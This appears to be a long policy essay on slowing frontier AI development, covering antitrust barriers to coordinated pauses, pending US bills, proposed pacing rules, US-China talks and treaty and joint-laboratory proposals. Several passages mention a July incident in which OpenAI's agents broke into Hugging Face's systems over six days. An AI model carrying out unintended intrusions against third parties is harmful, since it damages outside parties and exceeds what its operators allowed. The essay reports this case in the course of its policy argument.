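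Bringing back the old guidelines would not help much. They offered "safety zones" to collaborators with a combined market share of no more than 20%, or to joint research that had at least three independent competitors. A slowdown has to include nearly all the leading developers to be worthwhile, so it could not qualify for either zone. New guidance would need a separate rule for AI safety.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter. The department may say that it has no present intention of suing, say that it would sue, or decline to answer. In 2025 Felstead suggested that developers had not asked because, if the department declined to answer, they would have drawn attention to the plan and learned nothing. Even a favourable letter gives limited assurance. The department can change its mind, and neither the letter nor any agency guidelines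 would stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers in *Buist*, from suing.

A safe harbour passed by Congress would bind everyone. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers a model, since it lets companies exchange information about hacking threats without breaking antitrust law. In 2025 the Law Reform Institute drafted a similar exemption for companies that share information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce "a frontier model risk". Under the draft, the agencies could still ask a court to stop companies from using the exemption as cover for anticompetitive conduct. The exemption would protect incident reports and probably joint investigations. A promise to stop training probably does not count as "assistance", so developers might need a wider exemption to make the promise Amodei wants.

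Amodei hoped that the government would mediate the companies' discussions, or at least issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some of them. One route is section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a law about mobilising industry for national defence. It lets the president consult companies and approve voluntary agreements between them, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The White House could use it to host talks on pacing without waiting for Congress, if it considered pacing part of national defence. This is unlikely for now because Trump has rejected a slowdown.

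Informal encouragement from officials does not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price fixing by showing that officials had known about it and gone along. The White House accord has no legal force, so the companies that signed it gained no obvious protection when they agreed to meet and set common standards.

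Felstead thought the cleanest solution was a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring, even if they all stop on the same day.

### Whether companies need an exemption

Altman wrote in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start working with others on safety. He is probably right about most of that work. Felstead himself doubted that ordinary safety cooperation breaks the law, and worried mainly that fear of long lawsuits would discourage it.

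The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals who agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Almost none wanted a special exemption from Congress, but many wanted guidance or quick business review letters. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition, and that if safety could excuse a restraint on competition, many other social goals might too.

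These experts had good reasons to distrust exemptions, but they did not explain how a real slowdown would survive an antitrust challenge without one. Some said the rule of reason was enough to allow legitimate cooperation. But a court that treated the slowdown as an agreement to limit output would not apply the rule of reason, and even if a court did apply it, the *Engineers* decision would be an obstacle.

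Others think the request is self-serving. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate outside antitrust law. The companies do have something to gain. AI Central pointed out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences whether and when a competitor's model can pass it. It also noted that the companies own parts of one another, with Microsoft holding about 27% of OpenAI. ProMarket raised a similar worry about Project Glasswing, whose members share sensitive information and get a model that others cannot use.

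A slowdown would protect the leading companies' position, though it would also cost them some sales. Their self-interest does not show that the danger is invented, but it does affect the right design for a safe harbour. One that covered only temporary limits, required publication of the terms, admitted small developers and left the agencies able to intervene would be of little use to companies that wanted only protection from competition.

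### Hiring and pay

The Sherman Act also protects workers. Employers compete for researchers, and an agreement to stop competing can hold down pay just as a cartel keeps prices high.

In 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar for agreeing not to cold-call one another's employees. The companies settled, and a class action by employees, which also named Lucasfilm, ended in settlements worth about $435 million. Since 2016 the department has said that it may criminally prosecute employers that agree not to hire one another's workers or to hold down pay, if the agreement isn't part of a legitimate collaboration. Most of its no-hire cases have failed at trial.

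AI developers might have good reasons to agree not to recruit from one another's safety teams, so that the teams stay together, or to cap the pay of capabilities researchers, so that safety work looks more attractive. Both agreements would be legally dangerous and would harm the researchers. An agreement to move a fixed share of staff from capabilities to safety could also look like a limit on output. Anthropic was able to move more than 100 people to safety and security work in November because it made the decision alone.

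Courts are more tolerant of a no-hire promise that is necessary to a larger, legitimate project. If two companies lent researchers to a joint testing laboratory, they could probably promise not to poach those researchers during the project. A promise that covered all their staff, or had no end date, would go further than the project required.

Concentrating many of the best researchers at one employer could give it monopsony power, meaning that researchers would have few alternatives. American law allows a company to gain that power by making better offers, but not through exclusionary tactics, such as contracts that lock up researchers mainly to keep rivals from hiring them. It also lets the government block mergers that would leave workers or other suppliers with too few buyers. In 2022 a federal court stopped Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster because the merger would probably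 have reduced advances to authors of likely best-sellers.

Developers that jointly funded a safety institute and agreed on its pay scale could face more antitrust risk than a single employer offering generous pay. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court upheld an order against some of the limits American colleges had jointly placed on benefits for student athletes. The federal government is not subject to the Sherman Act, so a national laboratory could gather researchers without this risk.

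### The European Union and the United Kingdom

An American exemption would not protect developers abroad. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition, and also "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. Berger, in *Emerging antitrust risks in the expanded use of AI*, notes that the European Commission thinks competitors who use the same pricing algorithm will probably break this rule even without a direct agreement. Public statements like those made in September could therefore be riskier in Europe than in the United States.

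In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal standard. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. AI developers who agreed to hold back a technology that may endanger the public would also be rivals limiting technical progress, although the technology the carmakers held back protects the public.

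European law is also more open to justifications, since Article 101 includes an exemption. An agreement can qualify if it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only the restrictions it needs, and leaves real competition in place. Joint safety research could meet these conditions, and the EU already exempts some joint research. A pause by every leading developer would have difficulty meeting the requirement to leave competition in place.

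British law follows the same pattern, but in 2023 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority said that when it assesses agreements to fight climate change, it would count benefits to all British consumers, not just to the companies' customers. Nobody has extended this approach to AI, but it might help there because AI's worst harms may fall on people who never bought it.

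## Binding every developer through national law

Besides avoiding the antitrust problem, a national law can remove the disadvantage of being the first to slow down. In the prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B, racing earns a developer one point more than pacing, whatever the other does. If a government penalizes racing, pacing becomes the better choice in every case once the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds one point. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than two points. A no longer needs to trust B, because B faces the same penalty.

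Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, made a version of this argument in October. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quotes him saying that the industry has "too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary restraint to work. OpenAI took a similar position in June, writing in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic processes, rather than any single lab, should decide the pace of AI.

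An American law does much less to restrain foreign rivals. If A is American and B is Chinese, the law makes A pace but leaves B's payoffs unchanged. The United States could close its market to models trained without limits, but it could not stop China from building and using them. A national law can slow the race among American companies while the race between countries continues.

### Three proposals before Congress

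By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft.

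*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in how much the regulator can demand.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests models** | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
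| **Does release need approval?** | No, but the government can block a dangerous model | Yes, for every advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| **Can the regulator limit growth in capability?** | No direct power | No direct power | Yes |

Whether a law requires the regulator to approve each model or only allows it to block one matters most when the regulator is short of staff. MONITOR makes developers wait for approval, so a slow regulator delays them all, while FRONTIER lets them release a model unless the regulator blocks it first, so a slow regulator lets models through.

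SAFE is the only one of the three that deals directly with pace. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on development inputs such as compute. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Testing would come before a company uses a model internally, so SAFE would cover the imagined model M while its developer was using it to build a successor. But the draft doesn't oblige CAISI to use these powers, and CAISI answers to an administration that dislikes regulation.

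SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. For example, OpenAI would be liable to Hugging Face for a break-in like the one in July. This would make careless racing more expensive even if no regulator acts.

Hashim and colleagues give a start date for duties only for SAFE, and they consider that timing the draft's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed, or July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. In November, the AI Futures Project published a forecast titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". If that forecast is right, most of SAFE would take effect too late for the period that worries its supporters.

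None of the bills overrides stronger state laws, although the July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. States may well pass stronger laws. On 18 November Gavin Newsom, California's governor, released recommendations that would let the state set safety standards, order emergency shutdowns and cap the use of AI to improve AI, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. Many of the leading companies are in California, so such a cap could affect much of the industry before Congress acts.

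A bill that leaves state laws alone may lose votes. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, though the two are still talking. SAFE has one Republican backer. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump can veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

A fourth bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. The sponsors' summary, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance. Courts would have to decide how many human skills a model must match to qualify, and current models already match people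 at some of them.

### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026, Amodei proposed regulating AI roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. The government could block the release of a model that failed outside tests in one of four dangerous areas, with protections against political favouritism. His November outline has five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they publicly disclose serious incidents.
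2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer admits them.
4. **A speed limit on automated AI research.** Companies wait before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing.** The government blocks models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

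The important change since June is that the government could restrict models that a company has not released. June's rule would have let M's developer use M in-house, but the November version would allow the government to stop that use.

Amodei presents the speed limit as a way to draw a line within a wide range of activities. AI companies have long used models to write code for filtering data, which he considers harmless. At the other extreme, a future model could build its successor without anyone understanding how, which he thinks no company should allow. His rule would make companies use their older models for capabilities research for 60 to 90 days before switching to a new one, rather than sort research tasks into permitted and forbidden ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that safety work would be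 exempt.

The wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by training a series of slightly better models. Lifland and his colleagues assumed that the wait covers every small improvement when they estimated a two-month delay. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI called the waits "too fast" and said that nothing in the outline would stop progress from speeding up dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

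The pacing principle could have a much larger effect, but Amodei proposed no thresholds. He would leave them to an agency such as CAISI, so the result could be anything from a near-pause to no slowdown.

He wants the law to cover only frontier developers and to leave states free to go further. Companies that obeyed it could still be sued for harm caused by their carelessness.

### The AI Futures Project's proposals

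*How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published in August, suggests adopting its four limits roughly from easiest to hardest. The government could begin with a temporary pause, which needs little preparation, then choose between compute shares and the nine-month rule, and eventually move to a ceiling on risk.

The project wanted aggressive pacing to begin by the time AI fully automates software engineering, which it defined as the point when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. In August its members' median forecasts for this ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about whether to pace aggressively straight away, but agreed on starting trials immediately, ideally with a rule that companies use 5% to 20% of their compute for safety research.

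Since then the project has moved away from limits that depend on judging each model. In August it considered a risk ceiling the best system if a government could run it well. By December, Lifland preferred to cap the compute that companies use for AI research rather than adopt Amodei's capability thresholds. His colleagues Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield argued that scientists and regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so reviewing each model might only give companies a stamp of approval.

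The disagreement is mostly about what a regulator can know. Amodei's thresholds would let a company go faster once it had made its models safer, which a compute cap would not. But someone has to decide whether the models are safer, and the company knows more about them than the regulator does. As long as no one can measure safety well, a compute cap is easier to enforce and harder to dispute.

### The administration's position

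President Trump's public statements became milder during the autumn, but he still did not support binding rules. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". House Speaker Mike Johnson had said the day before that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, WLRN reported. Later that month, Trump described the White House accord as "morally binding".

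In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

The administration has acted more strictly than these words suggest. Its task force on AI, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Officials also held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer. Hashim and colleagues wrote that MONITOR's approval system would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Congress would add public rules and a legal basis to a power officials already use case by case.

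### Objections and replies

Many critics expect the largest companies to shape any law to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that the industry cannot restrain itself, and pointed out that Amodei's worries had not led him to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. He added that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, which supports a law with penalties over voluntary monitoring.

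Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, complained that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an October draft that would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei's essay argues for nearly the opposite. Bullock proposed testing Anthropic by writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether the company publicly supports it.

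Companies can also comply without changing much. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in thezvi that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept a separate policy of its own. He doubted that any rule on risk reports could be written to stop a determined company from gaming it.

Supporters of regulation answer that the rules can exempt small companies, so that compliance costs don't protect large ones, and that states can pass stronger laws if Congress passes a weak one. Neither reply addresses the problem that verifiers have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. SAFE avoids this by using government evaluators, and California has ordered a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

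Others object that Congress is too slow. Amodei wrote in June that lawmakers can take several years to act and that early moves on AI were at least a year behind the technology. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that, as of September, no bill from Obernolte and Trahan's AI package had reached the House floor, and that Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow." By contrast, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that FRONTIER went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, though introducing a bill is easier than passing it.

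A better reply is that Congress doesn't need to write the details itself. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that freezing perfect rules in place won't work, and he favours competing independent verifiers who are accountable for real outcomes. Delegating the details also takes time. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, but four years later a "critical" incident still had no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Emergency powers that take effect immediately, as in SAFE, are the best protection against such delays.

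Trump is most swayed by the objection that a slowdown would give China the lead. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that the United States was four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Chinese companies learn partly by copying American models and methods, and would have less to copy. The project also argued that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments, so racing might deliver the results to China. If China came close to dominance, the United States could speed up again.

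These replies justify a slowdown of months. They depend on an estimate of how much China copies, and on the government noticing in time that China is catching up, even though China could hide its best models. The project didn't claim that domestic law would make AI safe. In its illustrative example, a well-run American risk ceiling that keeps the country ahead cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 40%.

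### Telling a real limit from paperwork

A bill reduces the pressure to race if holding back costs a developer less, compared with its rivals, than it did before. These questions help to tell whether it would:

- **Does it cover every company that could take the lead?** If one strong developer is exempt, the others still lose by slowing down.
- **Does it cover models that companies use only internally?** A rule that applies only at release does not.
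- **Does it limit anything?** Risk reports and audits can reveal a danger, but a company can file them on time and train its next model as fast as before. SAFE's bounds on growth would count as a limit once CAISI set them.
- **What happens if the regulator misses a deadline?** If the developer may then go ahead, the rule is only as strong as the regulator's staffing.
- **Does breaking the rule cost more than it gains?** A $100 million fine with a 50% chance of detection costs $50 million on average, so a company that expects a month's lead to bring in $1 billion will pay it.
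- **Who chooses the tester, and who can overrule the result?** A tester that the developer hires and can replace has a reason to go easy on it.
- **When does it start?** Duties that begin in 18 months do nothing about the models that companies train before then, and may encourage them to hurry.

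## Reaching an agreement between governments

A national law slows one country's companies and leaves foreign rivals free to continue. An agreement between governments could remove that disadvantage. Competition law does not stop states from agreeing to hold back, but no higher authority can enforce their agreement. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but neither had offered to slow down.

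### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little else followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when the two leaders agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", a danger both governments face equally.

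Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested beforehand that the talks would go better if the two sides discussed chip exports in a separate forum. That separation is harder when the same two officials are in charge of both trade and AI.

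Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave the Chinese version, in which the two sides would "exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" in the dialogue, hold another round in November, and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The American version was almost the same, except that it referred to "super intelligence" and said the two leaders had agreed to use that term. Chinese official texts continued to use "AI".

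Neither text defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

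These gaps matter most in a case like the July break-in, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over six days. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. A phone line helps only if the government making the call knows what happened. If the target in July had been a Chinese power company, Washington would have needed OpenAI to notice, understand and report the attack before Beijing drew its own conclusions.

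Some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War hotline, which became more useful as the two sides added rules to it. Washington and Moscow set up the hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they signed an agreement to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and to give notice of certain missile launches. The AI channel does not yet have a list of events that require notice. There is also a risk that one side will not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

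### What happened in November

The US and Chinese governments spent October discussing whether their leaders' next meeting could lead to AI cooperation, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quoted him as saying that this had "nothing to do with competition". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's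 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance.

The promise could therefore mean very little, because an officer who approves a hundred machine-chosen targets in a minute is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in the VOA report that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

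The AI dialogue may never have taken place. UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November, but neither government appears to have announced that it was held. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear in early December. It also reported that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

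The two militaries made more progress. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that their working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that another, on unsafe encounters at sea, met in Shanghai later that month. Both groups have a narrow subject and regular participants. But the memorandum on preventing accidents that the two governments announced in September was still unfinished. Trump and Xi had another chance to settle the details of the AI channel at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

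### What each government has ruled out

Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Published estimates are closer to six to eight months. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought that Trump's confidence made him more willing to allow talks on AI, but considered an arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

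The Chinese government talks more about shared rules. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, said in October that China and the United States should jointly discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Xi repeated the point about human control to Trump in Shenzhen, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But a government can sincerely want to keep AI under human control without wanting to slow its development.

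Chinese commentators have mostly treated the American proposals with suspicion. Global Times had already described Amodei's pacing plan as a way to hold China back. China Daily's November editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) welcomed the dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. A few days later, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again, including those on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* described Xi's warm welcome of Trump in Shenzhen as partly an attempt to prevent more such restrictions.

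Chinese experts answered Amodei and Altman more directly at a forum in Hong Kong in early December. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI, said "development is paramount" and regulators should not curb progress because of any single concern. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful people with an interest in the outcome.

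Both men still left room for an agreement. Gao accepted restrictions on systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. These restrictions overlap with a limit on automated AI research but are narrower, because an AI system can help build its successor without changing its own goals. Gong urged the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Such an agreement would fill the largest gap in the September texts.

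The governments also disagree about who should make the rules. Xi wants the United Nations to lead, and in 2025 China proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. Trump rejects global regulation. For now, a deal between the two governments is more realistic than a treaty open to all countries, though China would have to accept talks outside the forum it prefers.

### A treaty to halt large-scale training

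The most detailed draft of a real limit on AI development comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. In November 2025 its researchers Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of more capable general AI until it could continue safely. People could keep using existing AI applications.

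The draft sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use.

| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | Allowed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

These limits are very low. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, so a developer could still train it under supervision. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 by outside estimates, or twenty times the ceiling. The imagined model M, at 8 × 10^25, would use eighty times the ceiling. The European Union's threshold for extra duties is ten times MIRI's threshold for a ban.

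The draft would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 processors to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. An H100 performs at most roughly 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24, so a group too small for the rule could break the ban only very slowly.

In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could train a model as good as M within MIRI's ceiling after a little over four years. The draft therefore bans research that advances towards superintelligence. It also bans research that would make the agreement harder to check, such as better ways of training one model across many scattered computers.

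The research ban is the most intrusive part. Governments have limited research before. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone produces them. But nuclear weapons research needed rare materials and government laboratories, while a researcher can test a new training method on a few chips and describe it in a short paper. Some of the banned methods would also make ordinary AI products cheaper.

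Governments could not apply all of this at once, because they would first have to find the chips. In an earlier MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher proposed that governments first build an "off switch", the technical and legal ability to restrict dangerous AI development, and then use it for an international halt. Building the off switch would require much less of a government than halting, and a government could do it while still undecided about the halt. The United States and China could each begin separately. The drawback is that a government might build the switch and never use it.

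The draft acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. It says its limits would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted them in late 2025, but warns that more capable AI or new development methods could make them inadequate. That risk has increased because developers now use existing models for a growing share of AI research, and a ban on new training runs would leave those models running. To keep the agreement working, governments would have to stop AI systems as well as people from doing the forbidden research.

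The two countries would also lose different things under a halt. American companies would lose the most revenue, since they have spent the most on the next generation of models. Chinese companies would lose the chance to catch up, because both sides could keep their current models and the American ones are better. A Chinese negotiator would probably ask for something in return, such as access to American models or chips for permitted uses.

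### One country stopping first

The AI Futures Project would act before a treaty is in place. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, then negotiate an international slowdown, and resume slowly if China refuses.

An agreement could provide far more time than the United States can gain alone. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a Plan A that assumes a strong international agreement and allows for a slowdown of about ten years. Plan B assumes that only the American government takes the problem seriously, and allows for one to three years. Lifland thinks safety research needs many years, so the main purpose of his pause is to get an agreement.

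There is a good precedent for a government committing first. On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Talks opened in Moscow in July, and on 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Negotiators had been working on a test ban for five years, and Kennedy's commitment, together with the shock of the Cuban missile crisis, helped them finish within two months.

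The three countries had already stopped testing once, in late 1958, without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and within about two months it had carried out dozens of tests, including the largest explosion anyone has ever set off. It had clearly prepared them during the pause. AI developers could likewise spend a pause preparing their next models.

The 1963 treaty also left out underground tests, because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Each could detect an atmospheric test from far away, but underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes. Both countries went on using underground tests to develop new warheads for decades. The nearest equivalent in AI would be an agreement that covered public releases, which everyone can see, but not secret training runs. Governments might reach it quickly, but it would do little to slow the race.

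Lifland's plan also has a time limit. If China needs about a year to catch up, as the AI Futures Project estimated, a six-month pause for negotiations would use up roughly half of the US lead. The September dialogue took four months to go from an agreement in principle to a first meeting. If China expected the United States to resume anyway, it could negotiate slowly and gain ground every month. Publishing an end date would reduce the temptation to stall, but China would then know how long it had to wait.

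### A single international laboratory

Other proposals would replace the race with a shared project. In October 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published *Taking Control*, which proposed a global cap on the compute used to train any AI system and a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. The consortium would be a secure, internationally governed laboratory that studied advanced AI and could shut down development or a deployed model in an emergency. A companion paper by Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed making MAGIC the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. Work on narrower AI, such as a system that only reads medical scans, could continue outside MAGIC.

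With only the cap, companies and countries would give up advanced AI and get nothing in return, and a laboratory without the cap would be one more competitor. With both, a country that stopped racing would still own a share of whatever the laboratory built. In the prisoner's dilemma table, this raises the 3 that each party gets from mutual restraint, and if that payoff rises above 4, the dilemma disappears.

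Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed whether such a ban was politically feasible or how states would enforce it. A year later the campaign group ControlAI, which Miotti founded, published a longer plan called *A Narrow Path*. Under this plan, countries would first use national rules to block the development of superintelligence for 20 years, and then build international institutions. One of them, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), would pool countries' resources and experts in a joint laboratory. This order is sensible because states cannot promise one another that the laboratory will have a monopoly until they can stop their own companies.

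Governments that pooled compute would have to agree on who controls it. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters found about 75% of their capacity in the United States and about 15% in China. If votes in a shared body were proportional to these shares, the United States could outvote all the other members combined, and China would have little reason to join. If every member had one vote, the United States could lose every decision despite supplying most of the chips. If both countries had to consent to every decision, either could block an emergency shutdown.

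One option is to require both countries to approve a new training run but let either one stop a run. If they disagreed, the run would not go ahead, which should be the default in a safety agreement. Either side could obstruct the project for unrelated reasons, such as a quarrel over Taiwan, but if one country could proceed alone, the two could end up racing each other within the joint laboratory.

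The location of the chips matters as much as the votes, because a host government could seize any chips on its soil. Splitting the chips equally between the two countries would limit the damage only slightly, since a government that took half of them could complete the same training run in about twice the time.

European states founded the physics laboratory CERN in 1954, and it has worked well, partly because particle physics has little immediate military or commercial value and CERN publishes its results. Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, is a closer parallel to a joint AI laboratory because it controlled a valuable technology. The American partner began with about 61% of the votes, and its share fell as other countries invested. But the Soviet Union did not join, and in 1971 it helped set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik.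 An American-led AI laboratory might similarly attract Britain and Japan while China builds its own.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments once seriously considered giving the most dangerous technology of their time to an international body. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspection alone would not work, because a plant that made fuel for power stations could quickly make material for bombs. They proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving countries only the harmless work. Any secret national plant would then be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to guess what it was for.

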